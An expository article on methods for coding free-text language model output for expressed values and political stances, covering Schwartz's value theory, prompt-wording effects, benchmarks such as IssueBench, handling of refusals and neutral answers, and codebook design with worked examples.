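# Coding open-ended language model text for expressed values and stances

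## Values, stances and the idea of coding a text

Coding open-ended text is a way of measuring which values a language model expresses. Researchers let a model such as ChatGPT or Claude write freely, for example an essay, a piece of advice or an argument. They then sort what it wrote into categories, following written rules called a coding scheme or codebook. Whoever applies the rules is the coder. Social scientists call the general method content analysis, and they used it on newspapers, speeches and interview transcripts long before language models existed.

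Suppose a user asks a model whether to leave a permanent job in a city planning office to join a friend's new firm. The model advises the user to save six months' rent before resigning and adds that the decision is the user's alone. It also mentions that some people in this position would think first of the job title, and that the user's father, a city employee like the grandfather before him, sees leaving as a break with family custom. A coder has to decide which values the advice supports. Most readers would probably agree that the savings advice supports safety and the remark about the decision supports independence. The job title and the family custom are harder to code because the model mentions both but recommends neither.

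### What the coder looks for

A value is a broad goal or standard that someone treats as worth pursuing, such as security, achievement or equality. A stance is a position for, against or neutral on a particular issue or claim. A text that advises someone to leave a job takes a stance, but it could do so for the sake of freedom, money or a sick parent in another city, so the stance alone doesn't show which value is behind it. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) makes a similar distinction, writing that values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern specific ones. Schwartz adds that people are seldom aware of their values until a decision brings them into conflict, which is a good reason to give a model dilemmas rather than routine requests, such as asking for a recipe.

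Some definitions require someone who holds the attitude or value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, adopt a definition in which an attitude needs an object, an act of evaluation and an agent who evaluates, and they treat the language model as the agent. A coder doesn't need this requirement, because an expressed value is one that a text supports or relies on, whether or not the writer holds it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Values in the Wild*, a study of real conversations with Claude. They judge values from observable patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

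The words "relies on" matter because the value's name may never appear in the text. If a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, Huang and colleagues would read a suggestion to reshape the role as expressing personal agency, and a suggestion to use the mismatch to build new skills as expressing professional growth.

The planning-office paragraph endorses security and self-direction. It mentions status only as something other people might care about, and respect for custom only as the father's value. A codebook that records only whether a value is present will count all four alike. Recording direction, meaning whether the text supports, opposes or only mentions the value, solves most of this problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) does this for advice, coding each value as encouraged (+1), discouraged (−1), discussed neutrally (0)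 or absent. But its measure of how closely the advice matches the model's stated values merges "absent" with "neutral", so a passing mention counts the same as no mention. The scheme also has no separate code for the father's values, so the coder has to treat his view as neutral discussion unless the advice sides with him or against him.

Which labels a text receives depends heavily on how each category is worded. In Rakshit and colleagues' final definitions, security includes reducing risk and uncertainty, so the six months' rent qualifies. Self-direction requires advice that meaningfully emphasises the user's own judgement; laying out options is not enough. Trying something new counts as stimulation only if excitement or challenge is itself the goal, so the move to a new firm does not qualify. Under a looser rule, almost any advice to change jobs would be coded as stimulation.

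Text written to a user's specification is the hardest to code. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion plainly guides what the model writes and fits Huang and colleagues' definition of a value, but they doubted that it could be attributed to the model. When they counted explicitly stated values separately, they told the labelling model to skip cases where the assistant only edited or transformed someone else's value-laden text, or wrote text no more value-laden than the user's directions required. Advice is better evidence of a model's values than a prayer, because the model has more choice in what it recommends.

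### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Many coding schemes take their categories from Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. The theory derives ten values from the needs of the individual organism, the demands of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups, which it treats as three requirements of human existence. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and make it hard for a group to hold together.

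The table follows the order of the circle, so the first and last rows are adjacent on it. The refined values came later and divide the same circle more finely.

| Basic value | Short gloss | Refined values | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation | Openness to change |
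| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious custom | Tradition | Conservation |
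| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Dependability; caring | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

Those rows contain seventeen refined values. The other two are face (protecting one's public image), which lies on the border between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) proposed the nineteen values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. One practical reason for the finer division was that, in earlier work on Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration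 has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A coder with ten categories would put both the six months' rent and an argument for stronger borders under security.

The order of values around the circle depends on how acting on one value affects the pursuit of others. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies far from benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation lies opposite tradition. Tradition and conformity both involve submitting to outside expectations, and the original ten-value circle puts them in a single wedge. Among the four higher-order groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence.

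Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the continuum of colours, where any division into named bands is partly arbitrary. Some coding disputes between neighbouring categories therefore have no correct answer, but a coder who confuses security with stimulation, which are far apart on the circle, has clearly made a mistake.

The circle also makes the theory testable. Because the theory concerns priorities, researchers first subtract each respondent's average across all the values, so that people who rate everything highly don't distort the result. Scores on neighbouring values should then rise and fall together, and scores on opposed values should move in opposite directions. The values' correlations with any outside variable, such as a vote or an attitude, should also peak at one point on the circle and fall steadily in both directions to the lowest point. If voting for the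 left has its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with security, the correlations should decline along one arc through benevolence, tradition and conformity, and along the other through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives religiosity as a typical case, with the highest correlation for tradition and the lowest for hedonism.

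In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who placed more value on conformity or tradition tended to disagree, as Schwartz had expected, and those who placed more value on hedonism or universalism tended to agree. Schwartz interprets this to mean that some people support this freedom out of concern for personal pleasure and others out of tolerance, so here too different values can underlie the same stance.

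The structure holds up well in people, though not perfectly. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch used data from 53,472 people, and their questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, the four higher-order groups of values kept their order, but both security values were near universalism, far from where the theory puts them. A set of coded texts may therefore show a value out of place even if the coding is sound.

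A language model's output also may not form the circle. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a Schwartz questionnaire, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With the standard instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about one particular thing, such as obeying all rules and laws, the correlations between values were close to the human circle. That looks more like skill at playing a described person than a value system the model brings to every conversation.

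Advice can also break the pattern simply because one paragraph can recommend several acts at once. The planning-office paragraph supports both security and self-direction, which belong to opposed groups. Schwartz notes that people pursue competing values too, but through different acts at different times.

### Why researchers turned to free text

The questionnaire in that experiment describes fictional people and asks how much each one "is like you". Schwartz acknowledges that a list of abstract values assumes respondents have put their values into words and can report them, and that even a set of portraits assumes they can recognise themselves by comparison. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for a language model, and Huang and colleagues think a model's score for "valuing hedonism" is unlikely to be informative about its behaviour. Ma and colleagues report from earlier work that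 the answers also change with how researchers ask the question. Real users usually ask a model for help rather than for ratings on a six-point scale, and that help often calls for judgement. Huang and colleagues classed 44 per cent of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 as mainly subjective. Free text is closer to what those users receive, but someone then has to turn it into numbers.

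### From prompt to claim

That conversion goes from prompt to text, unit, label, score and finally a claim about the model. Ma and colleagues divide the process into four broader stages (input, model, output and evaluation), and most decisions specific to coding fall in the last two.

The prompt determines what the model has to weigh. Rakshit and colleagues left the names of values out of their 4,941 advice-seeking scenarios so that the model would have to infer what was at stake. But they also gave the model definitions of the values before it wrote its advice, which no ordinary user does. The scenarios also cover the values unevenly, with 902 emphasising security and 355 emphasising stimulation. The response is one of many the model might have written, and another run could leave out the savings and dwell on the father.

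The unit of coding is the stretch of text that receives a label. If a response has three sentences about savings and one about independence, a coder who labels sentences records security three times and self-direction once, while a coder who labels whole responses records each value once. Labelling also takes judgement, and careful coders disagree. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two annotators chose each text's main value from Schwartz's ten and agreed 62.4 per cent of the time.

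A score then summarises many labels, for instance as the share of responses that support security, and a model's scores across a whole scheme make up its value profile. Finally, a researcher draws a conclusion about the model. This could be close to what was labelled, such as "In career advice, this model supports security more often than stimulation". "This model values security" is a much broader claim, because it also covers other kinds of request and perhaps something inside the model.

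An error at any link affects the final score, and careful work at later links may not remove it. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers to the planning-office question would support security if the user simply described the job. The researcher's prompt instead calls it a "secure job", which leads the model to bring up savings in 20 more answers. A coder who labels every answer correctly will report 60, which is 50% higher than the score an ordinary description would have produced.

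## Getting the model to write: essays, advice and arguments

In the planning-office example, which used invented numbers, adding one word to the prompt raised the security score by half. Researchers have measured wording effects just as large. Anyone collecting free text from a model has to decide what kind of text to ask for, whether to insist that it take a position, how much to reveal about what is at stake, and how many responses to collect.

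### The same questions in three formats

The Political Compass Test is a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. To see how such prompts affected the answers, the team ran the test on ten models with and without them, then had two of the models write about the same propositions in free text.

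When the models were not pressed to choose, many answers did not fit the options. Four of the ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Sixty-three argued both sides and 22 argued for one side.

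The team tried four ways of pressuring the models, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly responded to any of them. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions when the researchers made small changes to the wording, such as asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts".

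For the free-text version, GPT-3.5 and Mistral had to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar about each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it picked from options but mostly disagreed when it wrote. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition went the other way for either model. The pattern looks like a tendency to agree with multiple-choice items, to argue against whatever statement an essay is about, or both. If free writing simply revealed the models' real views, some of the changes should have gone from disagreement to agreement.

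The free-text prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, which many real users don't ask for. The essays were not stable either, since on 13 propositions GPT-3.5 agreed under one version of the prompt and disagreed under another.

Those models are now very old. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten newer models, on political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. For the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of matched cases. A multiple-choice score therefore partly predicts what a model will write, but in about three cases out of ten it doesn't predict which side the model takes.

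### IssueBench: prompts taken from real users

The researchers wrote the essay prompts in the 2024 study themselves, but Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) based those in *IssueBench* on requests from real users. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chats and filtered them down to 8,700 requests for help with writing about political issues. Four annotators then replaced the topic of each request with a blank and removed other details tied to the topic and any wording that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes, so a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about the blank. This gave 3,916 different templates.

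The researchers also grouped the political messages by subject and drew 212 issues from the groups. Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every template with every issue and framing gives 2,490,576 prompts. For the experiments, they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt, or more than three million responses per model.

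Each response as a whole receives one label.

| Label | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Presents only the favourable side of the issue |
| 2, mostly pro | Strongly favours the issue but briefly mentions the other side |
| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Describes the issue or balances the two sides |
| 4, mostly con | Strongly opposes the issue but briefly mentions the other side |
| 5, only con | Presents only the unfavourable side of the issue |
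| Refusal | Does not carry out the request |

Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses and disagreed on only 14 (2.8 per cent). They then tested 13 language models as classifiers, with eight versions of the instructions. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a macro F1 of 0.77. F1 combines how many of a classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and "macro" means that every category counts equally. Merging "only" and "mostly" raised the score to 0.88, and the classifier almost never mistook a pro response for a con response. The 0.77 may be slightly too high, because the team used the same 500 responses to choose the best classifier and to score it.

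With neutral framing, each of the eight models had a majority label, one that covered at least half of its responses, on at least 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those 180 it was pro or con. Most people would want some of these stances, such as consistently negative texts about domestic violence. But the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided, but stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

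Users can change the stance of a model's text by asking for a positive or negative one, but the model's default stance still has an effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive texts on 167 issues when asked for positive ones, and mainly negative texts on 197 when asked for negative ones. It often added a caveat that the user hadn't requested. The more favourable its texts were on an issue when the prompt was neutral, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

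These eight models date from late 2024, and newer ones behave differently. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six models ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election. They translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy propositions, most of them from online voter guides. The table shows the number of propositions on which each model had a majority label when the framing was neutral.

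| Model | Pro | Neutral | Con | No majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

In the Swedish study, the share of issues with a majority label ranges from 46 to 79 per cent, compared with 74 to 85 per cent in the 2024 study. This is weak evidence that models have become less opinionated, because the language, the issues and the number of responses all changed between the two studies. The differences between models are more informative. All eight models behaved almost identically in 2024, but in the Swedish study GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. A model can also take a firm stance on an issue without having a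 majority label. If 45 per cent of its texts are "only pro" and 45 per cent are "mostly pro", 90 per cent of them support the issue, but it is still counted under "no majority label".

The column of zeros probably reflects the prompts more than the models. Bruinsma and colleagues give, as one example of a neutral prompt, a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already specifies a side. On average, the five models other than Grok also supported both the introduction of a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these are politically opposed. The models seem to tend to agree with the proposition as worded. The labels also came from a single model, and the team had not yet finished checking them against human coders.

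### Wording that leans to one side

The phrase used to name a topic can tilt a prompt. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, points out that this phrase has to fit grammatically into every template, and that such phrases are rarely free of a stance. To measure the effect, Chalkidis built 2,700 templated prompts on six topics and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700, using real user messages as examples. Three people then ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Real and model-written prompts ranked about equally (average ranks of 1.25 and 1.26), ahead of templated ones (1.53).

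GPT 5.4 mini responded to both sets of prompts, and three other models scored its responses from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. Under neutral prompts, the average score in each setting was 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. The gap was widest on climate change. When the user neutrally asked for information, the responses leaned 1.63 points toward urgent action with templates and 0.39 with model-written prompts. The choice of prompts would have determined whether a researcher called the model strongly or mildly committed on climate.

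The score closer to neutral may not be the right one, and a single model wrote all the synthetic prompts. But the human annotators had independently read some of the supposedly neutral topic phrases, such as "the severity of" climate change, as taking sides, which supports Chalkidis's explanation. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the total difference under neutral prompts. Particular phrases therefore seem to cause the problem, and a researcher can look for them before running anything.

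The type of text requested made a large difference in the same experiment. With the model-written climate prompts, essays and posts averaged 1.98 points toward urgent action for users who leaned that way, and 1.00 point in the other direction for users who played down the urgency. When this second group asked for information or an opinion instead, the responses stayed within 0.14 points of neutral. A one-sided writing request therefore mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. Requests for advice, as in the scenarios Rakshit and colleagues used, are probably more like requests for an opinion, because the user leaves the recommendation to the model.

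Ordinary conversations, like those Huang and colleagues studied, contain a realistic but uneven mix of all these types of request. When Chalkidis sorted real messages by topic, type of request and the user's stance, only 7 of 54 combinations had more than 50 messages.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the vocabulary of a question, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This moved the free-text stance of the seven open-weight models by 0.27 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, and that of three newer closed models by 0.25 to 0.36. Adding a premise had a larger effect. For example, one version of a question might mention pressure on public services, and another immigrants' contribution to economic growth. Such premises moved the free-text stance of the closed models by 0.70 to 1.79 points.

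These premises come close to naming a value in the prompt. If a question mentions economic growth, a helpful answer will usually discuss growth, and a coder may then record prosperity as one of the model's values. The researchers note that a premise may change what a response discusses as well as which side it takes. If the user in the planning-office example wrote "I value loyalty to my family", almost every answer would mention loyalty, so a coder would learn little about the model from the mention. Direction would still be worth coding, because the advice could favor the family or go against it.

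### Asking for a position, or for variety

When a prompt contains only a question, different models tend to give the same answer for the same reasons. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared model essays with 1,039 short essays people wrote for 195 online debates in the *New York Times*, and with 448 longer ones from *Boston Review*. Five models wrote on the same questions from three kinds of prompt, which gave only the question, asked for a set of essays as different from each other as possible, or supplied one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography.

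The researchers called an argument unique if no other argument in the group substantially overlapped with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the probability that an argument would be unique in a random draw of *m* arguments that included it. If an argument has *d* matches in a group of *n*, that probability is C(*n*−1−*d*, *m*−1) / C(*n*−1, *m*−1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, a draw of five that includes one of the two has a 35/70 chance of leaving out the other, so the argument counts as half unique. A group's score is the average of these probabilities across its arguments.

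In the newspaper debates, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' when one typical argument was taken from each model. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same, while others wrote about religious ritual or hygiene rules in different cultures. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors presumably looked for people who would disagree, so a random group of people would probably have repeated each other more. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

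Asking the models to vary their essays helped with the number of arguments and also changed the stance. On yes-or-no questions, 56.1 per cent of the essays written from the question alone supported the proposition. When the prompt asked for variety, the share fell to 49.6 per cent, almost the same as the 49.7 per cent for human writers. The same models can therefore look slightly inclined to say yes or evenly split on the same questions, depending on the prompt. In both conditions, about two-thirds of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays. This last comparison is less secure, because the labelling model's stance labels matched a human coder's on only 70 per cent of the 20 essays checked.

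If the prompt supplies the position, the essay's stance is weak evidence about the model. But the model still partly chooses the supporting reasons, which often express values. Kim and colleagues found little variety in these reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human writers' supporting points were unique. When one model wrote from the viewpoints of different human writers, the average was 18.4 per cent. A value profile based on such essays may therefore rest on a few points that the model repeats.

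Researchers must also decide how many responses to collect, and from how many prompts. Models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bruinsma and colleagues set it to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and collected one response per prompt. The IssueBench team set it to 1 and collected five per prompt. Collecting more responses to one prompt improves the estimate for that prompt only. Because small rewordings produced contradictory answers in the Political Compass study, five responses to each of 100 prompts seem more useful than 500 responses to a single prompt.

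### When the model does not take a side

Some responses contain no position to score. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, studied this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In most of them, a simulated user first revealed a political view, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a response as a refusal if the assistant gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length. Five political identities, with 50 conversations each and three answers per conversation, provided up to 750 answers per assistant for measuring how stance varied with the user's views on abortion.

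| Assistant | Refusals on abortion | Answers left to score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0 |

Bruinsma and colleagues tested the same version of Grok and found refusals in 0.7 per cent of its Swedish texts. The two figures are compatible because a model can more easily avoid giving a personal view when writing a speech than when answering a direct question, and because the Swedish study labelled a balanced text as neutral rather than as a refusal. Anyone comparing refusal rates has to check how each study defined a refusal.

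Whether an answer is missing depends partly on the topic and the user. On climate change, five of the six assistants practically always took a position, so a score averaged over many topics will mostly reflect those on which a model readily takes a position. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and refused 97 per cent of the time with everyone else. Some answers are missing for technical reasons. In the Swedish study, 7 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were empty, almost all after reaching the length limit.

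Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 prompts about rent control. The model refuses or stays neutral on 80 of them, supports rent control in 15 responses and opposes it in 5. Support is 75 per cent among the responses that take a side, but there are only 20 of those. If an update to the model turned ten of the neutral responses into opposition, support would fall to 50 per cent (15 out of 30), even though the 15 supportive responses hadn't changed.

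Counting the other 80 as zero doesn't solve the problem. With support as +1 and opposition as −1, the model's average is +0.10, the same as for a model that always took a side, with 55 responses in favour and 45 against. Something similar happened when Timoneda compared two releases of Grok on abortion, on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which suggests that little had changed. But when Grok 3 did answer strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averages for the same users were between 3.9 and 4.7.

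A more careful approach is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. In the rent-control example, support would be 15 per cent if all 80 missing responses had opposed the policy and 95 per cent if all had supported it. Timoneda did this when measuring how far assistants move toward the user's own view on abortion. DeepSeek's stance shifted by 1.53 points for each step in the user's political identity, but depending on the missing answers, the true figure could be anywhere from −2.04 to 2.76. For GPT, which rarely refused, the range was 0.32 to 1.08. Only GPT's shift stays positive under every possible pattern of missing answers, though the most extreme patterns are unlikely.

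Whether a neutral response counts as missing data depends on the research question. It can't show which side a model favours, but it is evidence of how often the model takes sides. Chalkidis adds that "neutral" covers several kinds of behaviour, including giving a balanced account of both positions and declining to commit to either. A text that takes no stance can still express values. For example, an answer on abortion that gives equal weight to a woman's freedom to decide and to the protection of unborn life takes no side, but it treats both as worth pursuing.

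## Coding schemes: value lists from theory and value lists drawn from the text

Coding the values in a text requires a list of values and rules for applying it. In deductive coding, researchers take the list from an existing theory, such as Schwartz's, and look for its categories in the text. In inductive coding, they write down whatever values they find and group the names afterwards. With either kind of list, the rules can change the result as much as the list does.

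### Decisions in writing a codebook

Every count depends on the unit of coding. Studies of language models often use long units. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, asked models for advice of two to four sentences and rated each response as a whole. Huang and colleagues labelled entire conversations and acknowledge that their labels don't show whether Claude or the user brought up a value first. Coding each sentence separately, which is common in research on political texts, would preserve the order in which values appear. But some sentences, such as "That shouldn't decide this", can't be understood without the sentence before them.

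A coder who may give only one label has to pick the main value. The arithmetic is then simple, because the shares of all the values add up to 100 per cent, but conflicts between values are hidden. Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked for such conflicts in 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. GPT-4o-mini classified 92 of the messages as requests for personal advice. In 23 of those (25 per cent), it found at least two central values from different higher-order groups of Schwartz's circle, so a single label would have left out at least one central value in each. With so few requests, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 35 per cent.

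If coders may give a text several labels, the researcher has to choose whether to divide by the number of texts or the number of labels. Huang and colleagues found an average of 4.0 values per conversation, and "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of conversations but made up only about 6 per cent of all labels. A reader who sees either figure without its denominator could easily get the wrong impression. A coder who lists eight values per text will also raise every value's share of texts, even if the texts haven't changed.

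Researchers can record whether a value is present or how strongly the text expresses it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 too coarse for comparing whole responses, so they had GPT-4o-mini rate each of Schwartz's nineteen values from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept"). Finer scales can suggest more precision than they have. When 51 people used the same six-point scale, they gave an average of 3.23 to values that the researchers' classifier labelled irrelevant to the scenario. The values that mattered most to the scenario and the user averaged 4.44 in ordinary responses. A rating of 3 on this scale may therefore mean that the value is barely present.

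Some scales try to measure strength and direction together. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) had GPT-4o-mini apply such a scale to short explanations of why someone would support or oppose an action. They took the scale from work by Hanze Guo and colleagues.

| Score | Name | When the coder gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicted | The text denies, criticises or opposes the value |
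| 2 | Absent | The value plays no part and the text never mentions it |
| 3 | Mentioned but not important | The text refers to the value, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it |
| 4 | Present but not central | The value helps shape the text |
| 5 | Most important | Taking the value out would change the meaning |

The scale separates cases that simpler schemes merge, such as opposing a value and ignoring it. But its numbers don't measure a single quantity, so averaging them is risky. If one response rejects tradition (1) and another is built around it (5), the mean is 3, the score for a passing mention. Parappan and Henao avoided this by keeping only values that scored 4 or 5, which left a list of supported values and discarded the scores for opposition.

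Poole and Jahanbakhsh's six-point scale has no code for opposition, so an essay attacking tradition and an essay about tax software should both score 1 on tradition. This mattered little in their study, which tested whether advice matched a particular user's priorities. It would be a serious gap in a study of how models treat religion, for example, which would need to distinguish attacking a custom from never mentioning it.

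The codebook also needs a rule on whether implied values count. Huang and colleagues counted both stated and implied values for Claude, and found no values in only 1.4 per cent of conversations. For users, they counted only explicit statements, to protect privacy, and found no values in 54.9 per cent. When a user wanted a family reunion to strengthen "family bonds", they applied that label. They did not infer economic inclusivity from the user's comparison of resort and campsite costs.

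The same study used a separate prompt to ask how Claude responded to the user's values, including those the user "strongly implies". With this prompt, 64.3 per cent of conversations were coded as having user values, compared with 45.1 per cent under the explicit rule. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

A text can also name a value without recommending anything that serves it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their rating model never to raise a score only because a response names a value. A response that says "this supports benevolence" should get a 1 or 2 for benevolence unless it recommends caring for or helping particular people. The rule was useful because, in some conditions, they gave the advising model the names of the user's values and told it not to repeat them. Without the rule, a model that repeated them anyway could have raised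 its score just by copying words from its prompt.

Huang and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they counted stated values separately. That count would include Claude's explanation that it is presenting several perspectives because balanced information matters. They wanted to know which values appear explicitly in the model's responses, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted to know which values the advice would serve if the user followed it.

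### One piece of advice, three profiles

Suppose a user has a job offer in another country and asks a model what to do. The model writes:

> Take the posting in Lisbon. You have wanted to live abroad for years, and only you can judge what that is worth. Keep your flat here for six months in case it goes wrong. Your parents will say the eldest child stays close to home, but that custom shouldn't decide this. Your sister will miss your help with the children.

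A coder using Schwartz's ten values could reasonably fill in the table below. The single-label scheme records only the main value. The multi-label scheme marks every value the text mentions. The signed scheme gives +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for a mention without a recommendation.

| Value | Single label | Multi-label | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Security | – | 1 | +1 |
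| Tradition | – | 1 | −1 |
| Benevolence | – | 1 | 0 |
| The other six values | – | – | – |

The single-label scheme records this only as advice about independence. The multi-label scheme counts tradition equally with self-direction, although the advice is to disregard tradition. The signed scheme comes closest to recording what the advice recommends.

The difference grows when the researcher adds up the labels in each higher-order group. Security and tradition both belong to conservation, so the multi-label totals are 2 for conservation, 1 for openness to change and 1 for self-transcendence. A model that wrote a hundred responses like this one would look mainly conservative. In the signed scheme, security and tradition cancel out, which leaves conservation at 0 and openness to change at +1. But a text that never mentions security or tradition could also score 0 for conservation, so the researcher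 should always report the number of labels behind a signed total.

On the five-point scale, self-direction would probably get a 5, security a 4, benevolence a 3 and tradition a 1. The other six values would get a 2. Keeping only scores of 4 and above would give a fourth profile, consisting of self-direction and security.

Coders could dispute some of these codes. The sentence about the sister mentions a drawback of leaving, and a coder could argue that advising the user to leave anyway opposes benevolence, which would change the 0 to −1. Another coder might add stimulation because the user wants to live abroad, though that would not fit Rakshit and colleagues' definition. Both questions need written answers in the codebook before coding starts, because otherwise each coder will make up their own.

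### Schwartz, moral foundations and cultural dimensions

Schwartz's theory is one of several that researchers have applied to language models, mostly through questionnaires. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, traces moral judgements to a few intuitive concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. The psychologist Geert Hofstede derived his cultural dimensions from surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries. They include individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how far a culture tries to limit ambiguity through rules and plans).

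The three frameworks give quite different codes for the Lisbon advice.

| Part of the advice | Schwartz | Moral foundations | Hofstede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user can judge | Self-direction, supported | Liberty, if the list includes it | Individualism |
| Keep the flat for six months | Security, supported | None | Uncertainty avoidance |
| Family custom shouldn't decide | Tradition, opposed | Loyalty and authority, opposed | Individualism |
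| The sister will miss the help | Benevolence, mentioned | Care, mentioned | Collectivism, mentioned |

Moral foundations suit texts about right and wrong, such as an argument over whether to report a colleague's fraud. They separate fairness from care, whereas Schwartz places equality and social justice within universalism. Each foundation also has a matching violation, such as harm for care or betrayal for loyalty, which makes direction easy to code. But much of the advice people want from a model isn't about morality. Saving money, enjoying a holiday and doing well at work have no foundation of their own, so a model that gave only cautious financial advice could have an almost empty profile.

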